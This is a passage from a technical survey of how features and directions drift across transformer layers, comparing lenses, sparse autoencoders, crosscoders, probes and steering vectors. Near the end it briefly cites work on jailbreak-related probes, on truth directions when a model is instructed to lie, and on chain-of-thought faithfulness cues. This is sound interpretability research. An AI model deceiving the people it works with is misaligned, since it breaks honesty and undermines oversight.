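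The long middle phase fits other evidence that more changes at the two ends of a network than in its middle. But D leaves out anything the unembedding can already decode. The translator does not need to correct a feature that is already in its final direction, so that feature contributes nothing to the subspace. The subspace therefore describes where the lens corrects the state, which may not be where most of the predictive information lies.

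The scores also need a baseline that accounts for subspace size, because larger subspaces score higher even when they are unrelated. By a standard result for random subspaces, two unrelated subspaces would score about 0.33 if each had 15 percent of the stream's dimensions, and about 0.64 if each had half. The score does not depend on the size of D. If the correction becomes small near the output, noise may determine its strongest directions, and the score could fall even if no feature has moved.

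Lombardo and colleagues report that after the first layer, the tuned lens ranks the model's final choice first at about 20 percent of positions, compared with almost none for the logit lens. They conclude that the information is present but that the unembedding cannot read it. The first layer's output must contain the information needed to make the prediction, but as the "New York" example shows, it may not yet contain the prediction itself.

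### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own decoder, the Jacobian lens, is not trained to match the output. It uses the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one, which describes how a small change at layer l affects the end of the network. Because a change at position t can also affect later positions through attention, they define the matrix

J(l) = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t)

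over prompts, positions t and all positions t′ from t onward. The lens returns U·norm(J(l)h(l)), so the logit lens is the special case in which J(l) is the identity. The usual version averages over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

Their pseudocode sums the effects on all later positions instead of averaging them. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba models, does the same. If prompts have equal length and the average gives every pair of positions the same weight, summing only multiplies J(l) by a constant, which normalization removes. Averaging over t′ separately for each t would give more weight to pairs near the end of a prompt.

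In Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. It then applies the unembedding directly, so it still assumes a shared basis across the last block, where representations change most in many models.

The lens also combines a direction's effect at its own position with its effect on later positions. Skip connections contribute an identity matrix to the derivative at the same position, but the derivatives for later positions depend entirely on what attention moves there. A direction can therefore have a large effect on later tokens while keeping its meaning at its own position. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version restricted to the same position, which is better suited to questions about drift. They report that their qualitative results do not depend on such choices.

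The ranking of the decoders depends on the task. The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediate steps best on all six sets of prompts. On the questions that required several steps, removing its directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of the other two lenses. But it was the worst at predicting the next token, and at most depths it was worse even than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since they did not design the lens to anticipate the output. Its predictions may be poor partly because it has no constant term and so never restores the missing average write.

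In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens's directions were nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's. A very different basis could explain this, but so could amplification by later layers. Suppose a token's score depends on an early direction u with weight 1, through the skip connections, and on a perpendicular direction with weight 10, because later layers amplify it. The combined readout direction has a cosine of only 0.10 with u, even though anything stored along u still reaches the output unchanged.

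### What averaging derivatives hides

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that an average of Jacobians can look unlike any of the individual Jacobians. Suppose the later layers rotate a plane by 60 degrees in half of all contexts and by −60 degrees in the other half. The off-diagonal entries cancel, and the average is half the identity matrix. Someone who looked only at the average would see a shared basis that had shrunk, although the later layers rotated it in every context.

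Ostrow and colleagues show that the strength of the lens along a direction is the product of three quantities:

- the average size of the response to a small change in that direction
- how consistent the response is across later token positions
- how consistent it is across contexts

In the example above, the response has size 1 and a consistency across contexts of 0.5. The lens therefore favours directions that have large and stable effects, whether or not those directions account for much of the variance in the states. A direction the lens selects can provably account for an arbitrarily small or large share of that variance.

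By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear fit from the earlier states to the final ones if the states were Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from Gaussian, partly because of outlier dimensions. Without that equality, a Jacobian lens should not replace a fitted map between layers.

### Comparing components in the wrong basis

The unembedding can also mislead us about how parts of a network communicate. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin studied pairs of components in which the later one reads what the earlier one writes to the residual stream. He described the earlier component's write by the tokens it would promote through the unembedding, and the later component's input by the tokens that drive it in its own layer. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02, even though the components were connected.

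When he described both components in the basis of the second one's layer, the correlation for the same pairs rose to 0.28, and the pairs beat a random control of the same size in 76 percent of cases. The first result came from comparing descriptions in two different bases.

For the second comparison, he used a table with one vector for each token at each layer. He built it without training, by placing each token at a fixed position in many texts and averaging the resulting inputs to the layer's MLP. When he used the table to identify the eight tokens that most strongly drive a unit in the MLP, it recovered 58.9 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the unembedding and 1.6 percent by chance.

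Some of this advantage follows from how the table works. A unit first computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so multiplying its weights by a token's average state gives exactly the unit's average response to that token before the activation function. The table also includes everything that earlier layers have added about a token. It is useful for interpreting a layer, but we cannot infer from its success whether the old content rotated or later layers added new content beside it.

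### Choosing a decoder

The choice depends on what a successful result is meant to establish, and each decoder needs its own comparison.

| Question | Decoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's final readout already work at this layer? | logit lens | the same lens with a fitted constant |
| How well can an affine map predict the output from this state? | tuned lens | a constant alone, and a translator for the embeddings |
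| Has the old content rotated as a whole? | Procrustes fit between the two layers | no motion, tested on new text |
| Which directions have a consistent effect on the output? | Jacobian lens | the version restricted to the same position |
| Which tokens drive a component in this layer? | the layer's own token table | the unembedding |

The most direct way to test a layer-10 probe at layer 12 is to compare four readouts on held-out text. The first is the old probe unchanged, and the second is the old probe with a new threshold and scale. The third applies the old probe to layer-12 states after a fitted rotation maps them back to layer 10. The fourth is a new probe trained at layer 12.

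If the second works as well as the fourth, only the mean or scale has changed, and the old direction is still usable. If the third matches the fourth but the second does not, this is good evidence that the feature rotated with the rest of the stream, because the rotation was fitted without the feature's labels. If only the new probe works, the information is still available, but the feature has moved differently from the rest of the stream. If the rotation makes the old probe worse, the layers have probably added content beside the feature, as in the copying example, and the original direction is the better choice.

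## Tracking single features through the layers

The four-readout comparison requires labels for each feature. To follow thousands of features without labels, researchers train dictionaries of directions on the model's states.

### How a sparse autoencoder represents a state

A language model probably encodes many more features than its stream has coordinates, but only a few of them are active at any one token. A sparse autoencoder exploits this. From a state h it computes

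z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

where n is usually many times the number of coordinates and σ sets most of the entries in z to zero. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries active. A top-k dictionary keeps the k largest entries, while a JumpReLU dictionary removes every entry below a learned threshold.

A latent is an entry of z together with its direction. I use "feature" for what the model encodes and "latent" for the dictionary's estimate of it, because the two may not correspond. Each latent has a readout direction (its row of W_enc) and an encoding direction (dᵢ, its decoder direction).

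### Three ways to follow a feature

The simplest method trains a dictionary at each layer and matches their decoder directions. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair the latents one to one. If the columns of D_A and D_B are the decoder directions at two layers, they look for the reordering P that minimizes

‖D_A − D_B P‖²,

which is the same as maximizing the sum of the dot products between partners. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, instead give each latent the partner with the highest cosine, so several latents can share a partner.

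Another method trains one dictionary on the states of all layers. The third, the crosscoder, computes one set of activations from all layers together and gives every latent a separate decoder direction at each layer:

f = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc(l) h(l) + b_enc)

ĥ(l) = b(l) + Σ_i f_i d_i(l).

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, train it to minimize

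Σ_l ‖h(l) − ĥ(l)‖² + λ Σ_i f_i Σ_l ‖d_i(l)‖,

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

| Method | What counts as the same feature | What happens if a feature turns |
|---|---|---|
| Matched dictionaries | similar directions | the match gets worse |
| One dictionary for all layers | the same direction | one latent switches off and another switches on |
| Crosscoder | activity on the same tokens | the latent's decoder direction changes |

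Unlike the first two methods, a crosscoder does not rely on the layers roughly sharing a basis. If we rotated all the states at one layer, we could rotate that layer's encoder and decoder to match, and neither the reconstruction error nor the penalty would change.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation per token, which it scales by a fixed strength at each layer. It can therefore represent a feature that appears at layer 3 for one token and at layer 12 for another only by averaging the two cases or using several latents.

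*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a hybrid whose encoder takes the state at one layer and decoder predicts the state at the next, so each latent has a readout direction in the first layer's basis and an encoding direction in the next layer's.

### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained top-k dictionaries shared across layers on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, treating the state at each layer as a separate training example. The main dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had coordinates, with 32 active per state, and reconstructed the states about as well as single-layer dictionaries.

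If features kept their directions, we would expect a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, Lawson and colleagues divided a latent's activation at each layer by its total over all layers for the same token. This gives a distribution over layers, whose variance is zero if the latent is active at only one layer.

Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single latent was active averaged 54 to 88 percent of the variance for all latents together, so a typical latent was active at widely separated layers. For one latent on one token, the variance was about 1 to 10 percent of that latent's overall variance. On individual prompts, most of the activity was confined to a single layer.

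These percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of layers. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over depth, the total variance is (24² − 1)/12, or about 48. A latent with 80 percent of that has a variance of about 38. One percent of 38 is 0.38, the variance of equal activation over two or three neighbouring layers. Ten percent is 3.8, which corresponds to about seven layers. The reported range therefore includes both features active in only a few layers and features that span more than a quarter of the network.

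The contrast between one token and the whole dataset has at least three possible explanations:

- The model computes the same feature at different depths for different tokens, and soon erases or moves it.
- The same direction encodes unrelated features at different depths, and the shared dictionary gives them one latent.
- The feature stays where it was but drops out of the 32 largest activations, because it shrinks relative to a growing stream.

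The variances alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports dropouts of the third kind between successive tokens. For a typical latent, 5 to 11 percent of runs of activity were followed by exactly one inactive token and then another run. The same cutoffs can cause gaps between layers.

The share of variance within single latents and the similarity of neighbouring states both broadly increased with model size. But the entropy of the distributions, relative to its maximum, rose only slightly, and the fraction of layers at which a latent was active on more than 10,000 tokens showed no clear trend.

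*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a dictionary that selects one layer's state for each token, and reports more concentrated activity. For each of 87 out of 100 latents, the states selected for its strongest tokens all came from one layer. The test does not count any weaker activity at other layers, so it does not show that those features were absent there.

### What the tuned lens changes

Lawson and colleagues also mapped the states with pretrained tuned lenses before encoding them. If basis drift had been switching the latents off, making the basis more similar across layers should have kept them active at more layers. Instead, the share of variance within single latents fell to 37 to 41 percent. The single-token share rose, and plots for individual prompts showed a modest increase in activity across layers.

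Part of that rise comes from dividing by a smaller overall variance. If a latent's overall variance falls from 70 to 40 percent of the total while its variance on single tokens stays the same, the single-token share becomes 1.75 times as large. The test is also weak evidence about drift because a translator can perform later layers' computation instead of aligning old features.

A shared dictionary could also handle drift by learning a separate copy of each feature for every few layers. Lawson and colleagues found few pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, and the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.18 to 0.28. We would expect much higher cosines if the dictionaries contained many copies of features turning by 29 degrees per layer. However, this comparison would not detect copies that had turned by nearly 90 degrees.

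### Directions that change while the feature persists

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. For most latents, the decoder norm peaked at one layer and declined on either side, often gradually. The latents' directions were much more stable than chance, but most drifted substantially, even between layers where the norm stayed large. One latent kept its direction wherever its norm was appreciable, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

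A second crosscoder, which covered only the residual stream before an MLP and the MLP's output, suggests how the drift arises. Some of its latents were present only before the MLP, some only in the output, and some in both. For latents in both, the two decoder directions had a positive but fairly low correlation on average. Lindsey and colleagues infer that MLPs relay many features "without nonlinear modification, but along a different axis".

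The copying layer in the thirty-degree example also copied a feature onto a second axis, and the old readout still worked. A drifting decoder direction is therefore good evidence that the encoding has changed, but the old probe may still work.

Decoder directions can also rotate when a layer adds new content. The decoder fits whatever accompanies the latent at each layer, so if a layer usually adds information about dates when a past-tense verb is present, the past-tense direction will include some of that information.

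### Norms overstate how many layers a latent uses

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four language models. They measured how evenly a latent's decoder norms were spread across the layers by dividing the sum of the norms by the largest one. The result is 1 if only one layer has a nonzero norm and 8 if all eight norms are equal. They then set the input from one layer at a time to zero and applied the same formula to the relative changes in the latent's activation.

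In Pythia-410M, the norm score averaged above 7, but the functional score only about 2. A typical latent's activation therefore depended mainly on one or two layers, although its decoder wrote to nearly all of them. Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn features that span layers.

The functional score measures what the encoder uses, which can differ from what the model contains. If all eight layers carry exactly the same feature, an encoder can still take it from layer 10 alone, giving a functional score of 1. So neither score by itself measures persistence.

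Demou and colleagues' modified crosscoder hides random layers during training and builds the latents' directions from a small set of shared components. It roughly doubled the functional score and raised the average F1 score on six classification tasks from 47–68 to 68–74. These figures come from single training runs. The shared components restrict how a direction can change with depth, so an ordinary crosscoder is better for measuring drift.

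Cross-layer transcoders are a related design, with an encoder at one layer and decoders that predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that this helps distinguish new features from those carried forward. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), latents that did not line up with a single MLP neuron generally had over 80 percent of their decoder norm in later layers. Those later outputs may be further copies of the feature or consequences of it.

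### How many latents find a match

Studies that match features across layers differ on how long features last, partly because they define a match differently. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across layers of Gemma 2 2B and asked a language model whether the descriptions of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained significant for about five layers.

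In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead counted a latent as matched if its highest decoder cosine similarity at the next layer was at least 0.3.

| Model | Layer 0 to 1 | Layer 1 to 2 | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% matched | 84.0% | 60–70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.2% matched | 48.1% | over 95% |

Both models change sharply after their first layer. But in Gemma's next few layers, most latents have matching directions by this test, although Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matching descriptions there. Written descriptions may be less reliable in early layers, where many latents respond to several unrelated things.

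A cosine of 0.3 is also a lenient threshold, because it allows a turn of 73 degrees. A feature that turned 29 degrees per layer, with each turn independent of the others, would still pass after eight layers, but it would fail a threshold of 0.7 after three. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares pruned models instead of layers, uses 0.7 and requires two matched latents to be each other's best match.

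Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 leading directions of dictionaries from neighbouring layers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.92 in the later layers of GPT-2 and 0.51 in those of Gemma, although Gemma ranked higher on individual matches. The two measures can disagree because layers can share a subspace without sharing latents, and many latents can match even when the dictionaries' leading directions differ.

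Results from language models may not apply to other transformers. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines models trained on gene activity in single cells. In the 18-layer model, only 2 to 3 percent of latents matched a latent at the adjacent layer, and no layer-0 latent persisted past layer 11.

### When the dictionary causes the apparent drift

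Feature splitting can make a feature appear to turn. One dictionary may have a single latent for past tense, while another has separate latents for regular and irregular verbs. If each narrower direction is 0.8 times the shared past-tense direction plus 0.6 times a direction specific to that verb type, its cosine with the broad latent is 0.8. We would measure a turn of 37 degrees even if both dictionaries came from the same layer. Large dictionaries can also hide drift, because a feature is more likely to closely match an unrelated latent by chance.

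Randomness in training has similar effects, and Lindsey and colleagues mention it as a difficulty in grouping latents from separate dictionaries. Training two dictionaries on the same layer from different seeds gives a useful baseline, since any mismatch between them cannot be drift. If every dictionary instead starts from the same directions, the directions may match because training barely moved them, as with McCann's dictionaries, so a shared starting point does not replace the baseline.

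Differences in sparsity between dictionaries can make the same feature look different at two layers. Balagansky and colleagues used dictionaries whose average number of active latents ranged from 59 to 141 over the first five layers and from 68 to 83 over layers 5 to 24. They attribute the poor early matches mainly to this variation, and choosing dictionaries with more similar sparsity did improve their predictions of the next state. But sparsity was steady from layer 5, so it cannot easily explain why matching descriptions stayed rare until layer 10.

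A crosscoder's penalty can remove a weak feature completely. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 whenever the feature is present, and the feature's true component at some layer has length s. The best decoder norm w minimizes (s − w)² + λw, so w = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a component of length 0.15 gets a norm of zero and appears to have been erased.

When layers share a dictionary, the same pressure can hide a change in a feature's direction. After a 29-degree turn, the old latent still accounts for 76 percent of the feature's squared length, so reusing it with some error may give a lower loss than activating a second latent.

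Latents that appear in only one layer also need checking. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared two models and found that latents exclusive to one model tended to activate often and respond to several unrelated things. If the same happens between layers, some apparently new features could be artefacts of the dictionary.

### Judging a pair of latents

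Suppose latent A at layer 10 responds to past tense, and we want to know if latent B at layer 12 represents the same feature. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.60. In a second dictionary trained on layer 10, A's best match has a cosine similarity of 0.93, so randomness in training probably doesn't explain the difference between A's and B's directions.

We then run both dictionaries on the same new text. If A and B are active on nearly the same tokens and their activation strengths correlate at 0.9, splitting is unlikely. If B is active on only a third of A's tokens, all of them irregular verbs, splitting is the better explanation.

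Finally, we subtract each latent's contribution from the state at its own layer and compare how the model's output changes. If both subtractions lower the scores of the same tokens, A and B probably represent one feature whose encoding direction has changed.

| Decoder directions | Activity on the same tokens | Effects on output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| similar | similar | similar | one feature with little drift |
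| different | similar | similar | one feature that has turned or been rewritten |
| similar | different | different | one direction used for two features |
| partly similar | one is a subset of the other | partly similar | feature splitting |
| different | similar | different | two features that occur together |

The sizes of the effects are less informative than which tokens change. Cho and colleagues found that deleting a latent early in the network disrupted the following layers, while a late deletion changed the output directly. With one family of dictionaries, the deleted token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time, but deleting latents from other families on the same model had more lasting effects. Comparisons should therefore use dictionaries from the same family.

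Someone moving a probe should also compare the encoder directions. In Balagansky and colleagues' test between layers 19 and 20, matching latents by decoder directions alone worked about as well as using both encoders and decoders, while matching by encoder directions alone worked poorly. A readout may have to change to cancel interference from other features, even when its own feature's direction stays the same. We can check this by applying A's encoder row to the states at layer 12.

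### A feature that turns, or one that is recomputed

A feature whose direction rotates across layers can still be read out at every layer. If one layer instead erases the feature and a later layer recomputes it from other information, no readout can recover it at that position in the layers between. The recomputed feature may return along its original direction, so comparing only layers 10 and 14 could miss the erasure.

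The first check is to train new probes at every layer in between. If they all work, the information never disappeared, although the model could have computed a second copy independently before erasing the first. If they fail at some layer and a more flexible classifier also fails there, the model probably erased the information.

An intervention by Laptev and colleagues helps with the remaining cases. At layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed an earlier latent's contribution and checked whether its match at the end of the layer switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. Removing one predecessor reduced a latent's activation less when the latent had several active predecessors, in the stream and in the outputs of attention or the MLP.

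If the later feature B stays active after we remove the earlier feature A, B has another source. If B switches off, A's direction might have rotated into B's, but a later layer might instead use A as one of several inputs to a new calculation. Halving A is a more specific test. After a purely linear rotation, B's contribution should also fall by about half, as long as its activation stays above the dictionary's threshold. We can also replace what attention brings from other positions with its average. If B then disappears even though A is intact, the model was recomputing the feature from the surrounding text.

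## Testing a direction or a layer out of its place

Removing or halving a feature shows whether a later feature depends on it. We can test whether a direction from one layer still works at another by moving it there and measuring its effect.

Measuring the similarity between two directions cannot replace this test. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to the stream. For the same layer and behaviour in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, vectors trained to act at that layer alone were nearly perpendicular to vectors trained to act at all layers together. Basis drift cannot explain this, because both vectors belong to the same layer. A vector trained alone has to produce the whole effect, while one trained to act with the others shares the effect with them.

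High similarity can mislead too. Suppose the block at layer 12 uses only the stream's second coordinate. The vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.96, but only the first affects the block.

### Moving a vector or a probe

A steering vector is an encoding direction, while a probe's weights are a readout direction. If a state h at layer 10 becomes Mh + b at layer 12, an encoding direction e becomes Me and a readout direction w becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw. These changes are the same if M is a rotation, but they differ if M stretches the space. For example, if M doubles the first coordinate, e = (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while w = (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). Steering with a probe's weights therefore adds a second possible error to the transfer.

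The vector's length has to suit its new layer, because the stream usually grows with depth. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) adds

α·v/‖v‖, where α = c × (average length of reference states at that layer),

and uses three values of c for weak, intermediate and strong steering. The average should leave out the first token if its state is much longer than the rest.

We can then add four vectors of equal length at layer 12 and compare their effects.

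| Vector added at layer 12 | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The layer-10 vector, unchanged | tests whether the old direction still works |
| The layer-10 vector after a fitted rotation | tests whether it turned with the rest of the stream |
| A vector fitted at layer 12 | estimates how large an effect is possible there |
| A random vector | measures what any change of this size does |

A random vector spread over all coordinates is a weak control if the model uses only part of the residual stream. A steering vector for an unrelated behaviour is a stronger control. We should also measure damage, such as the rise in perplexity on unrelated text, and compare the vectors at strengths that cause equal damage. Otherwise, a poorly matched vector could seem to work just because we applied it more strongly.

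### Steering one model at different depths

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a separate steering vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains on six benchmarks. This may be because an early vector turns into the later ones as it passes through the network.

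To test this, the team subtracted the states of an ordinary run from those of a steered run. The shift was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained at the later layer. Training probably found different ways to improve the answers at different depths. Drift is a poor explanation because the shift has already passed through the layers in between and includes any rotation they apply. Perpendicular vectors can still have the same effect, but when they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 perpendicular to the originals, neither matched the original's accuracy.

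In Qwen, the shift was fairly uniform across tokens. One layer later, the cosine between a single token's shift and the average shift was at least 0.8, and it was above 0.3 at every depth. The vector may still have changed direction, since a layer that applied the same 90-degree rotation to every shift would leave the cosine at 1.

They also added Qwen's second-to-last vector after the final block instead of before it. Its effect was about as large as that of the vector trained for that position, but accuracy was lower than when the same vector was added in its original place, because much of the gain depended on the final block's MLP. Comparing it only with the local vector would miss this loss, so we also need the effect at the original layer as a reference. The last layer's own vector mostly raises the probability of starting an answer with "To", and adding "To" to the prompt recovers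 about three quarters of its gain.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature's decoder direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it at earlier layers, where it steered the model about as strongly. The most similar features in the other layers' dictionaries generally had weaker effects the further they were from layer 28. Both results make sense if the skip connections carry the added vector to layer 28 and the model uses it there. In that case, successful steering at layer 20 would not show what the direction means at layer 20. We could check by adding the vector at layer 20 and subtracting it just before layer 28. Any remaining effect would come from the layers in between.

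### Truth and persona directions

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) reports that probes transferred well to nearby layers, less well to distant ones, and better to deeper layers than to earlier ones. We would expect this asymmetry even without drift, since earlier states lack what later layers add.

A probe may also detect something other than the feature in its name. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trains truth probes on simple affirmative statements and tests them on other tasks at the same layer. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but at layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost all negated statements. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. The early probes may detect whether a subject and a property belong together, as they do in "Paris is not in France" even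 though that sentence is false. If we moved a layer-6 probe to layer 15 and tested it only on affirmative statements, it could score perfectly without detecting truth.

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report what they call a rotation of the truth direction. At each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they subtracted the average state for false statements from the average for true ones, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earliest layers, then perpendicular, and nearly opposite in later layers. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction, and it also appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

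This compares two conditions at the same layer, so it does not measure drift between layers. The original truth direction may not have rotated either. Suppose the first axis encodes whether a statement is true, and later layers add the planned answer on a second axis at three times the strength. The difference between true and false statements is then (1, 3) for honest answers and (1, −3) for lies. The cosine between these vectors is −0.8, but a probe along the first axis works equally well in both conditions.

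Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads in honest runs with their averages from lying runs changed both the answers and the geometry. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that the behaviour and the geometric change have a common cause, without claiming that one produces the other. That cause could be heads that bring in the instruction from earlier in the prompt. Anyone moving a truth probe to a later layer should test it under both the honest and the lying instructions.

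Persona vectors, which represent character traits, also change abruptly at particular attention blocks. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds that they change gradually in the early layers, then sharply when the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, is added to the residual stream. Of the individual attention and MLP outputs, only those around the transition gave substantial control over the traits. The sharp change looks more like new content than a rotation, because adding a strong persona signal would tilt the vector toward that signal without moving the earlier direction.

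Some steering directions stay similar across many layers. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors fitted in Gemma-3 12B for different cues planted in the prompt, each at its own layer. Three of them, at layers between 12 and 41, had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. If each layer of this 48-layer model turned directions independently by 14 degrees, as estimated earlier from Oskin's smaller models, the cosine after 29 layers would be about 0.42. The measured similarity is a little higher, even though the cues differ as well as the layers. In a separate comparison between datasets, a vector fitted at layer 3 matched none of the others.

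### How long a written direction lasts

The earlier figures for how much of a write's direction survives to the readout come from an experiment in *Through the Looking Glass*. Oskin added a vector w to his 12-layer model at 10 percent of positions just before a chosen layer, with a tenth of the stream's median length there. If Δ is the resulting change in the final state, the vector's survival is

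cos(Δ, w).

Survival was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 for vectors added before layer 11, the last layer, depending on the kind of direction.

A survival of 0.11 can occur even when w arrives intact, if the layers respond with a perpendicular change nine times as long as w. The ratio Δ·w/‖w‖², which earlier helped to distinguish growth from rotation, would still be 1. A cosine of 0.11 therefore doesn't mean that the network erased nine tenths of the vector.

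Survival also depends on how many layers the vector passes through before the output, as well as on how well each layer preserves it. A vector added before layer 2 passes through ten layers, while one added before layer 11 passes through one. If every layer multiplied survival by 0.80, survival would be 0.11 for the first vector and 0.80 for the second. The low survival of vectors added early is therefore not enough to show that early layers preserve directions less well than late ones.

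A vector added before layer 3 had a cosine with its original direction of 0.89 after one layer, 0.70 after three and 0.25 after nine. A constant factor of 0.89 per layer would give 0.70 after three layers and 0.35 after nine, so the number of layers crossed accounts for most of the decline. To compare depths fairly, we would add a vector at each layer and measure its cosine with the original direction after the same number of layers. The bottom of the network does seem different, since the rotation fitted to the states was 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1 but only 10 to 18 degrees at each later step.

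Random directions survived best at every depth, and the directions along which the stream varies most usually survived worst. This supports the earlier suggestion that the layers mainly change the directions they use and that random vectors underestimate the drift of real features.

Oskin also tested whether the fitted rotations predict how an added vector changes in later layers. Three layers later, the resulting change in the state had a cosine of 0.70 with the original vector and 0.60 with the rotated one. Rotating a steering vector before moving it to another layer may not improve the transfer, at least in this model.

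A direction can persist across layers and still have little or no effect on the output. In Oskin's experiment, a vector added at layer 8 raised an unrelated target token only 1.1-fold. Oskin then installed a unit at layer 10 that responds to the vector and writes the target token. The unit had no effect alone, but together with the vector it raised the token 3.5-fold. A steering vector may therefore fail at a new layer because nothing after that layer uses it.

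He also used the readout directions of units that the model had learned itself. Adding one layer-10 unit's readout direction at layer 8 moved its token from rank 1,116 to rank 32. Across twelve units, 86 percent of such effects passed through the chosen unit. The directions still worked when he added them two layers earlier. However, the addition in the first example raised the unit's activation by 24 standard deviations, so the result does not show that layer 8 uses the direction in the same way on ordinary text.

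### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Whole-layer tests give a layer a state from the wrong depth. If we skip layer 10, layer 11 receives the state meant for layer 10. If we repeat layer 10, it receives its own output the second time.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used one million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues had already deleted layers one at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Sun, Pickett and colleagues later studied skipping and reordering in *Transformer Layers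 as Painters* (2025).

In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deletion, which does not require a fixed basis. Let g₁ and g₂ be the writes of two neighbouring layers. Swapping them changes the state by

[g₁(h + g₂(h)) − g₁(h)] − [g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)].

Each bracket contains only the effect of one layer's write on the other layer. Deleting the first layer also removes its whole write, g₁(h). If each layer rotated the stream by 29 degrees, in a plane unrelated to the other layer's, a rough calculation gives an error of 0.33 times the state's length for the swap and 0.50 times for the deletion. Swaps can therefore do less damage than deletions even when there is considerable drift.

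Models can also tolerate deletion for reasons unrelated to the basis. If a layer's write is small compared with the stream, removing it changes the state very little. Several layers may also do similar work. For example, if six layers each add 1 to the correct token's score and the next-best token scores 4, the model can lose any one of those layers and still choose correctly. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust than Pythia partly because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages redundancy.

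*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* finds that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first half. Skipping them also has a much smaller effect on later computations and on the output. Their smaller contributions could explain both effects. A late layer's position also matters, because skipping it disturbs fewer later layers.

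Repeating a layer is harder to interpret than skipping one. A layer that adds a past-tense signal might add it twice, and a layer that turns a feature by 29 degrees might turn it by 58. Making the same change twice could cause damage even if the layer's input and output share a basis. Comparing the layer's neuron activations in the two passes would help. If the same neurons respond to the same tokens, the layer can use its own output much as it uses its usual input.

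### Computation that needs several layers

Deleting one layer at a time also misses computations that depend on several layers together. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, isolate this dependence by running every subset of a group of neighbouring layers. For two layers, the joint part is

g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h),

which is the second bracket in the swap formula. For larger groups, they subtract everything that smaller subsets explain.

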